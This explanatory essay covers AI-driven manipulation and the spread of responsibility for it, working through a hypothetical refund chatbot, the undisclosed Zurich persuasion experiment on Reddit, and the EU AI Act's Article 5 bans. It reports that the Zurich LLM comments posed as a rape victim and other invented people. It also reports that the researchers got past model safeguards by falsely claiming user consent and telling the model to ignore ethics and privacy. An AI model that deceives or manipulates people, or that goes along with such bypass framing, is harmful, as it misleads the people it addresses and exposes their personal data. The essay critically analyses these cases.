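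The position of the reminder is a bigger problem for the shop's customers. In the experiment, the reminder was inserted by researchers who wanted the model to be honest. In the shop, the manager writes the background instructions and could add whatever she liked to each customer's message. A dishonest manager would leave the ban out. The only safeguards she couldn't remove would be those the developer had trained into the model or ran on its own computers. With a model such as Llama, which anyone can download, she could remove some of those too.

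Trained refusals have some advantages over a conscience. The manager can't bribe or frighten the chatbot, and if it reliably refuses to state false rules, it does so in every shop that uses the same model. But a clerk who refuses remembers what the manager asked him to do, and he may warn the customer, tell a colleague or report her. When a chatbot refuses, the manager can reword the request or switch to another model, usually without anyone finding out. And a wording that gets past the refusal in one shop will probably work in the others, while a trick that works on one clerk may not work on the next.

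*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) raises a longer-term worry about relying on well-behaved machines. In its mathematical model, people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf, and preferences that do well become more common. A technology that increases cooperation at first can then make cooperative preferences rarer among the people, until they no longer want the technology. In the shop, managers who could count on the chatbot to refuse dishonest requests would have less need for scruples of their own, so fewer of them would choose such a chatbot next time. This result comes from a model population, not from observing real managers, but it suggests that a refusal that works today may not keep the people who depend on it honest.

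### Missing distress

A clerk who hears a customer's voice crack may stop pushing the voucher. The refund chatbot has only her text, and the theory of mind experiments showed that models can correctly infer something about a person and then write as if they hadn't. If she mentions halfway through a long message that her rent is due, the chatbot may keep pushing the voucher. It could also miss that a customer is confused or recently bereaved.

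The persuasion evidence suggests that, for most purposes, a system with this weakness can still be an effective manipulator. Models have out-persuaded experienced humans with little help from personal details, and o3 did well with people in MindGames while asking them almost nothing. Some kinds of manipulation require even less understanding. A chatbot can wear a customer down by making her repeat herself without knowing anything about her.

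Poor social understanding mostly removes a reason for the system to stop. A human swindler who sees that his victim is about to lose her home may at least hesitate. A chatbot that doesn't recognize her situation will press her as hard as it presses everyone else, even though the same pitch may cost one customer a little money and another her rent.

A person misusing a persuasive system can also make up for its gaps in understanding people. A fraudster who aims the system at people who have recently lost a husband or wife has already decided whom to exploit and why they are vulnerable, so the system only has to keep talking to them. The gaps are more likely to limit misuse when success depends on one particular fact about the target, as in an attempt to get a cautious official to reveal a password.

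Better social understanding wouldn't necessarily make these systems safer. A model that noticed the customer's fear about her rent could use that knowledge to point her to the refund or to sell her a quick voucher. That would depend on what its developers and the shop had trained and told it to do.

### The undisclosed persuaders on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Users post an opinion and invite others to change it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its author a "delta". heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers used 13 accounts, and The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The people who received these replies did not know that a program had written them.

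The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their results in the draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. *Generic* replies drew only on the post itself. *Personalised* replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. *Community-aligned* replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

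| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% |
| Comments by human users | 2.7% |

The comparison with humans is uneven because the last row includes every direct reply to a post, however hurried, and the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which were more than half of those they had answered. But the generic replies also did better than about 96% of the community's most successful human persuaders, so the models were clearly persuasive.

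Personalisation added 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 478 posts. This result agrees with the larger experiments and shares their limitation that every model could still read what the person had written.

The accounts also used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the community's moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft breaks down its results only by the three kinds of reply, so nobody can tell how many deltas the comments with invented biographies received. Arguing with someone who has asked for arguments can be honest persuasion, but these comments were deceptive even when their arguments were good.

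The table sets out what each of the parties controlled and what it knew.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | The design, the prompts and the decision to post each comment | That users hadn't consented and that the community banned AI-written comments |
| University | The ethics review and its own rules about whether the advice was binding | That its ethics committee had serious doubts about the plan |
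| Reddit | The accounts and the tools for detecting fake ones | Nothing until afterwards, by its own account |
| Model developers | What their models would refuse to write | That people might misuse the models, but apparently nothing about this study |

The researchers met both the control and knowledge conditions for every comment. They said they had read each one before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, so someone on the team approved "I am a black man" knowing that no black man had written it. They apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post (2025) that deception can be justified in research with high social value, though consent is central to ethical research because respect for people depends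 on it.

The researchers have a point about the value of testing on real users. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same community's posts, which deceived nobody but couldn't show whether a real user would change their mind. But the moderators said they often help researchers who approach them first. And even if the experiment required hiding that a program was writing, it didn't require inventing a rape survivor, so the researchers' argument justifies the concealment much better than the lies.

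The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. The university stressed that this advice wasn't binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project. That is partly right, but the university chose a system in which a committee could see the problem and not stop it, which is close to an active responsibility gap. The principal investigator later received a formal warning, and the university said its committee intended to review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

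Reddit's share of the responsibility looks small. Its chief lawyer said that neither the company nor the moderators knew about the experiment, and the researchers wrote in their draft that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. Thirteen accounts are easy to miss among millions. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the company has since improved its automated detection, so not knowing would be a weaker excuse next time.

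The researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. To get the personal profiles, they told a model that the users had given informed consent, and that it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". They would not have needed to say either if they had been sure the model would comply anyway. A human assistant could have asked to see the consent forms, but the model had no way to check the claim, and a model that rejected every such claim would be useless to researchers who really do have consent. The developers could still have trained their models to refuse more requests to infer strangers' ethnicity or politics.

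If the model were a moral agent, being lied to about consent would excuse it for building the profiles, but not for the invented biographies, because nobody's consent could make "I am a black man" true of a language model.

There was no responsibility gap here, because people designed the deception and read every comment. If the researchers had let the comments go out unread, they would have known less about each lie, but only because they had chosen not to look. That would be as poor an excuse as the clerk's deleted email.

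### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans some uses of AI outright, and two of its bans concern manipulation. In the text of 2024, Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
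4. The resulting decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same conditions about distortion and harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament had the ban extended to manipulation and deception. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the penalties took effect that August. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (2025) that the Commission's guidelines on the bans aren't binding, although courts are likely to find them persuasive. A company that breaks the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide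 turnover, whichever is higher.

The words "or the effect" mean that nobody needs to have intended the manipulation. The Commission says the ban can apply even when a system learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water, causing one of them to have a heart attack. The wording therefore covers a system that fails to detect vulnerable users as well as one that aims to exploit them.

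Fault still matters in practice, because a company that didn't intend manipulation is mainly at risk if it was careless. The Commission wouldn't count incidental manipulative behaviour as purposeful manipulation as long as the provider had taken appropriate precautions. It takes a similar view of false statements that a model makes up by accident, provided that the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

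The harm threshold excludes much more. Suppose the shop sells to customers in the EU, and its manager has the chatbot tell 500 of them the false rule. Each loses £160, and the shop gains £80,000. The rule is deceptive and plainly distorts their decisions. The Commission says that the number of people affected counts towards whether harm is significant, but also that the effect on individuals has to be significant in each case. A £160 loss might be significant for a customer whose rent is due, but probably not for most of the others. A fraud that takes a little from many people could therefore escape the ban, even though persuasive systems make this kind of fraud easy.

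Article 5(1)(a) probably wouldn't have prohibited the Zurich experiment either, even if Switzerland were in the EU. The Commission says that using AI to impersonate people can count as having the objective of deceiving them. But the article also requires significant harm that results from a decision the deception led someone to take, and a person who changes her mind about teachers' pay hasn't suffered significant harm. A rape survivor might be badly hurt to learn that software had pretended to share her experience, and the Commission does count psychological harm. Her hurt, though, would come from discovering the deception, not from a decision it led her to take.

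The Act's duties on users also don't apply to someone who uses a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission says crime never counts as purely personal, so a fraudster can't rely on this exception. But if a man used a chatbot to manipulate his brother into selling him a car cheaply, and committed no crime in doing so, the exception might cover him. The company that supplied the chatbot would still be bound by the ban.

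Other laws cover some of these cases. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision, as a false rule about refunds almost certainly would. It doesn't require significant harm, or proof that any customer changed her behaviour.
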